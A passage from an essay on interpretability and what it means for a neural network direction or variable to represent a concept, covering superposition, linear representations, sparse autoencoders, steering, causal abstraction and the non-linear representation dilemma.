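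How well this arrangement works depends on how rare the features are. Let each be present with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exactly two features are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which gives a total squared error of 0.5. All three are present with probability *p*³, which gives a total of 3. The expected error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If the network instead used one neuron for each of two features and always output *p* for the third, the expected error would be *p*(1 − *p*). Superposition has the lower expected error when *p* is below 1/3. Its error is 0.004 at *p* = 0.05, compared with 0.048 for the alternative, and 0.56 at *p* = 0.5, compared with 0.25.

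Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon add about 0.31 to each other's readings. ReLU alone wouldn't remove this interference, but a network can learn to subtract a small amount from each reading before applying ReLU.

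The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer with thousands of neurons could hold far more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear how much of this carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

### Defining a concept by pairs of words

Researchers have meant several things by the hypothesis that concepts are directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, list three. One is that the vector differences between "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman", and similar pairs all point the same way. Another is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a direction changes the concept in the output without changing anything else. They set out to show how the three meanings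 are related.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything that can vary in the output while the rest stays the same. In practice, it specifies a concept by a list of counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept male⇒female, for example, has pairs such as (king, queen) and (man, woman). Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French.

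A language model turns the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers λ(*x*). It also has a list γ(*y*) for each word *y* that it could say next, and the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). A concept has a linear representation among the output words if, for every pair, the difference between the two words' lists is a positive multiple of one direction, *g*. The link with probes follows in one line:

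log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(*x*)·*g*

where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. So the direction that the word pairs share is also the right one for predicting from λ(*x*) whether the output will be male or female. Park and colleagues define a second direction, for steering, by using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that adding it to λ(*x*) makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting any separable concept, such as whether the word is French.

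The two directions are usually different lists of numbers. Park and colleagues relate them through a special way of measuring angles, under which separable concepts are at right angles. Ordinary angles are unsuitable because training doesn't determine them. One can stretch the word lists and compensate in the context lists, which changes the angles but none of the model's probabilities.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences within pairs lined up with a common direction much more closely than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French words to Spanish words also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male⇒female direction didn't. When they added increasing amounts of the male⇒female steering direction after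 "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

These results cover only the model's last step, where it produces a word. Park and colleagues don't address the intermediate layers, which most claims about features concern. The researcher also decides how general the concept is by writing the list of pairs. If every pair were about royalty, the same method might find a direction for "female monarch". The researcher then learns whether the model has a single direction for the concept the list defines.

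A later paper from the same group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimates directions for more than 900 concepts in a hierarchy. It predicts right angles and particular shapes from how the concepts are nested. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where, under the theory, they shouldn't. If so, finding them is weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts into a hierarchy.

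Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of different claims. For example, if we multiply a neuron's activation by 10 and divide by 10 every weight that later layers apply to it, the network still computes the same function. But a steering direction now needs an entry ten times larger for that neuron, while a probe needs one ten times smaller. If the steering direction and the probe were the same list of numbers before, they now differ. So "the direction for fear" is ambiguous unless we specify whether it's for reading the activations or for changing them, and two studies that report such a direction may not support each other.

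### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

Park and colleagues start from concepts that they already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without being told what to look for. It takes a layer's activations *h*, turns them into a longer list of feature values *f*, and tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a direction, and *f* gives the amount of each direction to use. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the following loss, averaged over activations from a large number of texts:

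loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the feature values that pushes most of them to zero, and λ (now a number) sets the weight of the penalty. Training could reduce the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long, so researchers usually fix the length of the directions.

The three-feature example shows what the penalty is for. Those three directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal both *W*₁ and 1.5*W*₁ + 0.5*W*₂ + 0.5*W*₃. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second 2.5λ, so training favours the description with one active feature.

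Without the sparsity penalty, one could also mix the features together in countless ways and adjust their values to compensate. Yao and colleagues point out that the penalty removes much of this freedom, though generally not all of it. A sparse autoencoder therefore finds a network's own features only if those features are sparse, and using this loss function means assuming that they are, without testing it. Researchers also choose λ and the number of directions, and an autoencoder with more directions often splits a feature into narrower ones. This makes it harder to maintain that researchers simply discover how general a network's features are.

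### Evidence that directions carry abstract content

Some of the directions researchers have found clearly represent more than particular words. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the model's computation used features shared by the three languages, along with others specific to the language of the question.

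A feature that responds to both photographs and texts about a concept can't be a detector of certain letters or pixels, because the photographs and texts share none. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to intervene on it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this on a large scale with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They found their directions without a sparse autoencoder, by measuring how a small change to a layer's activations would alter those of the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones, and averaging this over 1,000 prompts. They then combined the average with the weights that turn the final layer into words, which gave them one direction per layer for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" thus captures what generally makes the model more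 likely to produce "spider", now or later, rather than whatever leads to the word in one particular text.

They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the "spider" direction was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the activation values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

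The researchers also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the "spider" direction already contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6". Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model works out "spider" first and the number of legs afterwards.

The same direction also works in different questions. After researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. In a larger test of sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps succeeded most often for countries and least often for number words. When the model was answering in Chinese, swapping the directions for the English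 words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

This is good evidence that some directions carry content that the model can use in many ways. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are the model's own, because the candidates came from the vocabulary. The basic method has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express or has no name.

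In another experiment, they gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage under the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks depend on the language, so the model must also represent it somewhere other than the "Spanish" direction.

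Gurnee and colleagues also extracted directions for concepts by averaging activations, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. They split each direction into a part built from their word directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from some category and tried to change which item it named. With the two parts scaled to the same size, swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Most of a direction that a researcher labels "spider" may therefore have little effect on whether the model says "spider".

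### Circles, curves and onions

A single direction gives one number. The days of the week don't fit on such a scale because they repeat, with Monday following Sunday. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that language models arrange the days around a circle, and the months too.

One direction isn't enough to distinguish the days of the week. If Monday is at the point (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal intervals around a circle, Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal position of 0.62, so distinguishing them also requires the vertical position. The two positions aren't independent, because a horizontal position of 1 forces the vertical position to be 0, and neither means anything on its own. Treating them as two features therefore wouldn't let researchers understand each feature separately, as decomposability was supposed to.

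Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such shapes make a difference to what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. Then they checked whether answers that were far apart in the activations were also far apart in the output. This table shows the correlation when they measured distance in the activations along the curve and when they measured it in a straight line:

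| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Ages and letters don't form a loop, but their curves bend so much that the straight-line distances are a poor guide.

They also moved the activations step by step from one answer to another. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Moving in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. This could happen because the straight line passes near the centre of the circle, where the model doesn't normally have activations. The line's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas every day is at a distance of 1.

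A circle of this kind probably comes from the training text. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Karkada and colleagues (2026), among others, with showing that the similarities between days appear in the statistics of the training data and shape the model's activations. Suppose the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week and falls smoothly with that distance. Moving every day forward by one then leaves the table of similarities unchanged. The strongest patterns in such a table are a sine wave and a cosine wave that repeat once a week, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

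Another kind of counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a sequence back, and the networks distinguished the positions in the sequence by order of magnitude instead of by direction. As a rough illustration, let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and shrink each successive letter by a factor of ten. The sequence B, A, C becomes 2 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 2.13. No direction has a value that gives the second letter, so the network has to identify the first letter and subtract it, which is why these codes are called onion representations.

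### How the view can respond

The onion networks are the easier case for defenders of the hypothesis to explain. Csordás and colleagues found that only the smallest networks relied entirely on this code, while larger ones had linear representations. Elhage and colleagues had already said that non-linear codes are possible, though they expected them to be inefficient. Defenders can therefore treat the hypothesis as a claim about what large networks usually learn, but not about what any network must learn.

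Defenders can accommodate the circles by giving up the idea that a feature is always one-dimensional. Yao and colleagues note that linearity doesn't require one-dimensional features, since a network can add a two-dimensional feature to the others just as it adds a direction. The day of the week would be a plane within the layer's activations, and each day would be a point on it. This keeps most of the hypothesis but doesn't explain the steering results. The straight line from Monday to Thursday stays within the plane, so predicting that steering along it will produce odd answers also requires knowing that the days lie on a circle.

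They could instead say that each day is a feature with its own direction, and that the seven directions happen to form a circle. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. But if researchers may redefine the features whenever a representation looks non-linear, even giving every input its own direction, nothing could count against the hypothesis. They need an independent test of which description is right. If the test is whether interventions lead to natural behaviour, interventions along Wurgaft and colleagues' curves do better than those along straight lines.

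Directions may still be good enough for many concepts. *Curveball Steering* (2026) compared a non-linear steering method with a linear one and found that the non-linear one did better when the activations were strongly curved. Where the activations are nearly flat, a direction is a reasonable approximation. The evidence counts against the stronger claim that directions account for everything a network represents, which Smith criticised in 2024 as the "strong" feature hypothesis.

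Researchers still have to choose the concept when they use curves instead of directions. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) notes that Wurgaft and colleagues choose a concept's shape before fitting the curve. They also chose the days as categories in advance, by averaging together all the questions with the same answer. Their experiment shows that the model keeps the days in order around a loop, but not that "Wednesday" is one of the model's own units, rather than "midweek" or "two days after Monday".

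## The view that a concept claim presupposes a higher-level model of the computation

We can decide whether a point on the circle of days stands for "Wednesday" or "two days after Monday" by identifying its role in a calculation. An algorithm for counting forward through the week needs variables for the starting day, the number of days to add, and the answer. If the point is the value of the answer variable, it stands for "Wednesday", even if the question described that day as "two days after Monday".

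Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop a general version of this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their account, something inside a network can represent a concept because it plays the role of a variable in an algorithm that the network implements. The claim "this direction encodes fear" is then incomplete until someone specifies the algorithm and the variable. Sofroniew and colleagues specified neither for their emotion directions. Gurnee and colleagues came closer with their experiment swapping "spider" for "ant", because the result fits a two-step algorithm that identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs.

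Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use Marr's levels to reach a similar position. They place the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the implementation level, about which researchers already know nearly everything. They place descriptions of what a network computes at the algorithmic and computational levels, with representation at the algorithmic level. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so getting the same outputs isn't enough. They also distinguish level in this sense from generality. A feature for a very general concept is still lower-level than a circuit built from many features.

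Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that how much detail an explanation should include depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to steer a model needs less detail than one who has to guarantee that it's safe. Yet they also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by the structures it learned. Establishing whether a network has only one algorithm is harder than it sounds, and explaining why requires some definitions.

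### Causal models and abstractions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. Neural networks, computer programs and logic circuits can all be written this way. Intervening on a causal model means replacing a variable's rule with a constant and running the rest as usual.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their account with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have so far failed. Because the task is about a relation between relations, some psychologists thought that it required symbols and that neural networks would never generalise on it properly.

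The obvious algorithm has seven variables. A₁ to A₄ are the four objects. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1 (yes) if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

What would it take for a network to implement this algorithm? The simplest case is a *constructive abstraction*. We sort the network's neurons into groups that don't overlap, one group for each variable of the algorithm, leaving some neurons out if we like. We then give each group a rule that converts its activations into a value of the corresponding variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two also agree under interventions:

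τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎)

*L*ᵢ is the detailed model (the network) after intervention *i*, and *H*ω₍ᵢ₎ is the simpler model (the algorithm) after the corresponding intervention. "Run" computes the values of all the variables, and τ converts the network's values into the algorithm's. So intervening on the network and then converting should give the same result as converting and then intervening on the algorithm.

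The most important interventions in practice are *interchange interventions*. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and then lets the network finish its computation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give a network that implements the algorithm for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer has two neurons for each pair:

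ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

The first two add up to *a* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| and the other two to *b* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|. After a second layer of four neurons, the output is

*y* = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

where 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. (Some copies of the paper give the last weights as +0.99 rather than −0.99. The output would then be 1.98 when neither pair matches, which is the wrong answer.)

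| Input | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |

The first pair's two neurons are the group for B₁, and the conversion rule sets B₁ to 1 if their activations are equal. We can test this with the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for which the network answers no. If we replace the first pair's activations, 0 and 0, with the 1 and 0 they have for (1, 0, 1, 1), the output drops to 0, so the answer becomes yes. The algorithm gives the same result, because changing B₁ from 1 to 0 makes it equal to B₂.

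Every other swap works too, because any first-pair activations can occur together with any second-pair activations. A swap therefore always leaves this layer in a state that some ordinary input also produces. Other interventions can make the network's answer differ from the algorithm's. For example, no input of 0s and 1s sets both of the first pair's neurons to 1. If we set them both to 1 on the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the conversion rule still gives "match" and the algorithm's answer is still no, but the network's answer becomes yes.

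Since these two neurons play the part of B₁, Geiger and colleagues would say that together they represent the sameness of the first pair. Neither neuron represents anything on its own in this algorithm, because the algorithm has no variable for it. But we could also describe the network with a more detailed algorithm that checks whether *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂ and whether *x*₂ is greater than *x*₁, and concludes that the pair matches if neither is true. In that algorithm, a single neuron does represent something, namely "*x*₁ is greater than *x*₂". Both descriptions are correct, so we can't say what the neuron encodes without choosing one of them.

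The choice of algorithm also affects what counts as a mistake. For the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), in which neither pair matches, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.001, so the output is about 0.008 and the network answers no. This is an error if the network is supposed to be running the original algorithm. But a more complicated algorithm, with an exception for cases where one difference is more than 199 times the other, would also answer no, so under that algorithm there is no error. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest some reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. It may predict more, or the larger system may correct such outputs as errors. So on their view, we can say that a network misrepresents something only if we are willing to prefer an algorithm that describes the network less accurately.

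Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and they use the algorithm to work out the contents of what lies between them. For example, B₂ stands for sameness of expression if *x*₃ and *x*₄ stand for facial expressions, and for sameness of shape if they stand for shapes, even though the neurons and weights are the same. A full account of why some direction means "dog" would still need to explain how the input pixels or words come to be about dogs.

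### Describing one circuit in two ways

Few trained networks are this tidy, so Geiger and colleagues let researchers re-describe the network before sorting it into groups. They call a reversible re-description a *translation*.

Their example is another circuit for the same task. Its variable D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, like B₁. D₂ is computed directly from all four inputs and is the final answer, which the output copies. No other variable depends on D₁, and no variable records whether the second pair matches.

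We can define a new variable that is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches and the new variable is 1, the second pair must match. If the first pair doesn't match and the new variable is 0, the second pair must also match. So D₁ and the new variable together determine D₂, and we can replace D₂ with the new variable without losing information. Under this description, the circuit is exactly the original algorithm.

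The interventions are much less natural than before. In the original algorithm, we make B₁ equal to 1 by setting it to 1. Setting D₁ to 1 in the other circuit has no effect on the answer. We also have to give D₂ a new rule that checks only whether A₃ equals A₄, which is closer to rewiring the circuit than to changing a value in it.

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system meets this definition depends on which translations we allow. If we allow all of them, the other circuit implements the original algorithm and somehow represents the sameness of the second pair. The vehicle of that representation can't be a neuron or even a set of activation patterns, so they identify it by the operations that would put the circuit into the relevant state. They acknowledge that many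 people will feel the circuit isn't really running that algorithm.

### How researchers search for an algorithm

Translation is hard to forbid because a trained network may need it to match a higher-level model. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the paired-equality task and couldn't match groups of its neurons to B₁ and B₂ until they rotated the activations of a layer.

A made-up example shows why a rotation can help. Suppose one neuron holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂. Their activations are (1, −1) on an input where only the second pair matches, and (1, 1) on an input where only the first pair matches. We want to transfer B₁ from the second input to the first. Copying the first neuron's activation changes nothing, because it is 1 on both inputs. Copying the second neuron's activation changes both B₁ and B₂. But half the sum of the two activations is B₁, and half their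 difference is B₂. So we can compute B₁ from the second input and B₂ from the first, then convert back to neuron activations, which gives (2, 0). Apart from scale and sign, this change of coordinates is a 45-degree rotation.

The function that does this conversion is the *alignment map*. Nobody knows the right map in advance, so Geiger and his colleagues introduced a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search. The researcher proposes an algorithm and decides how many of the map's output numbers to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. Starting from an arbitrary map, a computer runs the network on one input and converts the activations. It replaces the numbers reserved for a variable with those from another input, converts the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's answer under the same swap.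 Training adjusts the map, but not the network, to make the answers agree more often.

Researchers score the map by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on data held back from training where the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A perfect map scores 100%. On a task where yes and no are equally common, guessing scores 50%.

This improves on an ordinary probe in one respect, because a swap has to change the network's answer in the right way. But training the map to meet this requirement may teach it to produce the right answers by itself.

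### When every algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search originally used only rotations and similar linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens with maps of any complexity, provided they are reversible. They proved that if a network and an algorithm meet five conditions, some map will always align them perfectly:

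1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always give different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that clearly produces it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
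5. The network gives the correct answers for the task that the algorithm solves.

The proof numbers the inputs and uses a map that writes the current input's number into every position. Input 12 becomes (12, 12, 12) and input 7 becomes (7, 7, 7). If we reserve the first position for B₁, we can always recover B₁ from it, because the number identifies the input and the input determines B₁. Swapping B₁ from input 7 into input 12 gives (7, 12, 12), which no single input produces. The map has to convert this back into activations, but we are free to choose which ones, so we work out the algorithm's answer for this swap and choose activations that make the network give it. Such activations exist by the third condition, and there are enough of them to do this for every possible swap.

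In effect, the map contains a table of the correct answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The hand-built network was very different, because swaps there led to activations that ordinary inputs also produce. In the proof, a combination like (7, 12, 12) has to lead to activations that *no* ordinary input produces, since the map has already matched the ones that ordinary inputs do produce to other combinations.

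Two of the theorem's conditions limit what it shows. The fifth requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so nobody can use the theorem to show that an image classifier plays chess. The second rules out some networks, including the hand-built one, where inputs beginning 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give activations of 0 and 0 for the first pair. No map, however complicated, could align that network with an algorithm whose intermediate variable is a copy of *x*₁, because the network no longer has that information. But most real networks may meet the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly meet it before training, and they found no violations in the small networks they trained.

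They then tested whether such maps can be learned. They trained small networks on the paired-equality task, with each object given as a list of four numbers, until accuracy exceeded 99%. They then tried to align the networks with three algorithms. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second computes whether the first pair matches and does everything else in a single step. The third has only one intermediate variable, a copy of the first object.

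With linear maps, the algorithms that compute sameness fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third. This looks like a finding about where the network stores the variables. But with non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, and the difference between layers disappeared. (The network can implement both at once without contradiction, because one is the other with a step left out.)

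The most complex maps reached over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs, even on an untrained network with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this network, because the network can't do the task. A likely explanation is that random layers still pass on all the information about the input, so a powerful enough map can do the calculation itself and then push the network towards the right answer.

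Sutter and colleagues found an even starker result in language models. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which researchers can examine at every stage of training. The task was to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The non-linear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although only those with at least 160 million parameters learned the task during training.

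The exception was the copy of the first object, for which accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map, because further tests suggested that the network does keep the identity of the first object. If they are right, a low score may mean only that the map was too weak.

Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. Researchers have no agreed way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy, and an earlier debate about how complex probes should be did not produce one.

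### Rocks and automata

Philosophers encountered a version of this problem much earlier. On a simple view of computation, an object runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this view makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. If a program alternates between "on" and "off", we can call the rock's first and third states "on" and its second and fourth "off". On the simple view, the rock has then run the program.

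David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such pairings leave out two requirements. A program's state usually has several components, and each should correspond to its own part of the object. The causal relations between those parts must also match the program's, including what would have happened if a part had been in a different state. We have no reason to think the rock would have behaved as the program requires if its second state had been different.

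The pairings in Sutter and colleagues' proof are harder to dismiss because they do give the right results for what would have happened if any number of variables had taken their values from other inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument that probably applies to all the causal accounts of implementation that philosophers have proposed.

Someone who agrees with Chalmers might still object that the numbers an alignment map produces aren't parts of the network, because in the proof each of them depends on the whole layer. But this objection would also rule out rotations, in which each number is a mixture of many neurons, and then the trained networks wouldn't implement the paired-equality algorithm either. So the objection rules out too much unless we can explain why some mixtures count as parts and others don't.

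### Cheap implementation, expensive explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and are content to say that a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, because we can use each map to control the network's answers. They doubt that we could ask for more if we cared only about a single network and a fixed list of inputs.

But we nearly always care about other inputs as well. Suppose a child does the paired-equality task correctly with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. We would expect her to succeed with a pair of arrows too, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that whatever plays the part of B₂ in her head represents at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation has to support predictions of this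 kind, and perhaps also predictions about what the system would do after further training. A map with a table of answers inside it can't do this, because the table has no entry for the new input. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task.

This is a reasonable reply, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports it. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to train the map. But the same maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. So passing some test on new inputs isn't enough, and the researcher has to decide how different the new inputs should be.

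The two papers disagree about how hard the maps were to learn. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions, which even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn. Sutter and colleagues report that reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for most of the combinations they tried, and that description fits only the algorithm that copies the first object. The disagreement matters because the theorem would have little practical importance if nobody could learn these maps. But a modest non-linear map was enough to align an untrained language model, so a researcher who uses such maps could report a concept that isn't there.

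The reply also changes the original view. If activations got their content simply by playing the role of a variable in an algorithm the network implements, the theorem would imply that the same activations have a great many contents. Geiger and colleagues agree that causal role alone isn't enough when the aim is to predict unobserved behaviour. Naming an algorithm still makes a concept claim more precise, because it specifies which swaps should change the answer, and how. But whether the claim is true of the network in any interesting sense depends on whether the same variable, located in the same way, still works for inputs that weren't used to find it.

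### Whether linear maps are special

Most researchers avoid the dilemma by allowing only linear maps. This stops the trick in the proof, because a linear map can't set the output for each combination of inputs independently. It also excludes the re-description of the circuit with D₁ and D₂, where the new variable was 1 when the two were equal. No weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ is high for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but low for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

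A real case has the same structure. Researchers trained a language model on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, and at first found that only a non-linear probe could reliably predict the colour of the disc on each square. Nanda and other researchers later found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of by whether they are black. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert either description into the other. If we allow only linear maps, we have a reason to say that the model's own concept is "mine" rather than "black", which we wouldn't have if we allowed any map.

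The usual justification for the restriction, from Elhage and colleagues, is that the next layer can read a direction in one step. Geiger and colleagues add that no known causal variable in a pretrained large language model requires a non-linear map. In small networks, though, Csordás and colleagues' onion codes are a clear counterexample.

The experiment with Pythia offers better support, because it doesn't start by assuming that variables are linear. Sutter and colleagues tracked the 410-million-parameter model through training, and it began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout, even before training, so its score doesn't show what the model had learned. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model improved and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation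 hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

I'd put weight on the comparison rather than on linearity as such.

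## The view that content depends on how a state is used

Philosophers of mind want to explain how any state of a brain or machine comes to be about something, whereas Geiger and colleagues take for granted that a network's inputs and outputs are about something. Many of these philosophers deny that a state can be about dogs merely because it occurs when dogs are present. They look at how the rest of the system uses the state, and often at why the system came to use it that way.

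### The disjunction problem

Suppose that a state means "dog" because dogs cause it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes two difficulties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for this idea in 1987. First, a dog affects a brain through a chain of causes, including the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and it's unclear why the state should be about the dog rather than one of these. Second, if a horse in poor light sets off the state, we want to call this a mistake. But horses in poor light are then among the state's causes too, so it's unclear why it doesn't mean "dog, or horse in poor light", which would make it correct. Fodor called this second difficulty the disjunction problem.

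The earlier unit that was active on 90 of 100 dogs and 80 of 100 wolves raises the same question. It may mean "dog or wolf", or it may mean "dog" and activate on wolves by mistake. If it means "dog or wolf", the 80 wolves that activated it are successes and the other 20 are misses. If it means "dog", those 80 are false alarms. Even a record of the unit's activation on every possible picture wouldn't settle which reading is right, because it wouldn't show which activations are mistakes.

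If we chose the reading that gives the fewest mistakes, no unit could ever be wrong. On the dataset with wolves, "dog or wolf" gives 38 mistakes and "dog" gives 98, but "whatever activates this unit" gives none on any dataset, so we would always choose it. Counting only what activates the unit in good conditions, such as clear light, would exclude the horse, but a wolf may activate the unit even in perfect light. It's also hard to say which conditions are good without already having some idea of what the unit is for.

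### Content from function

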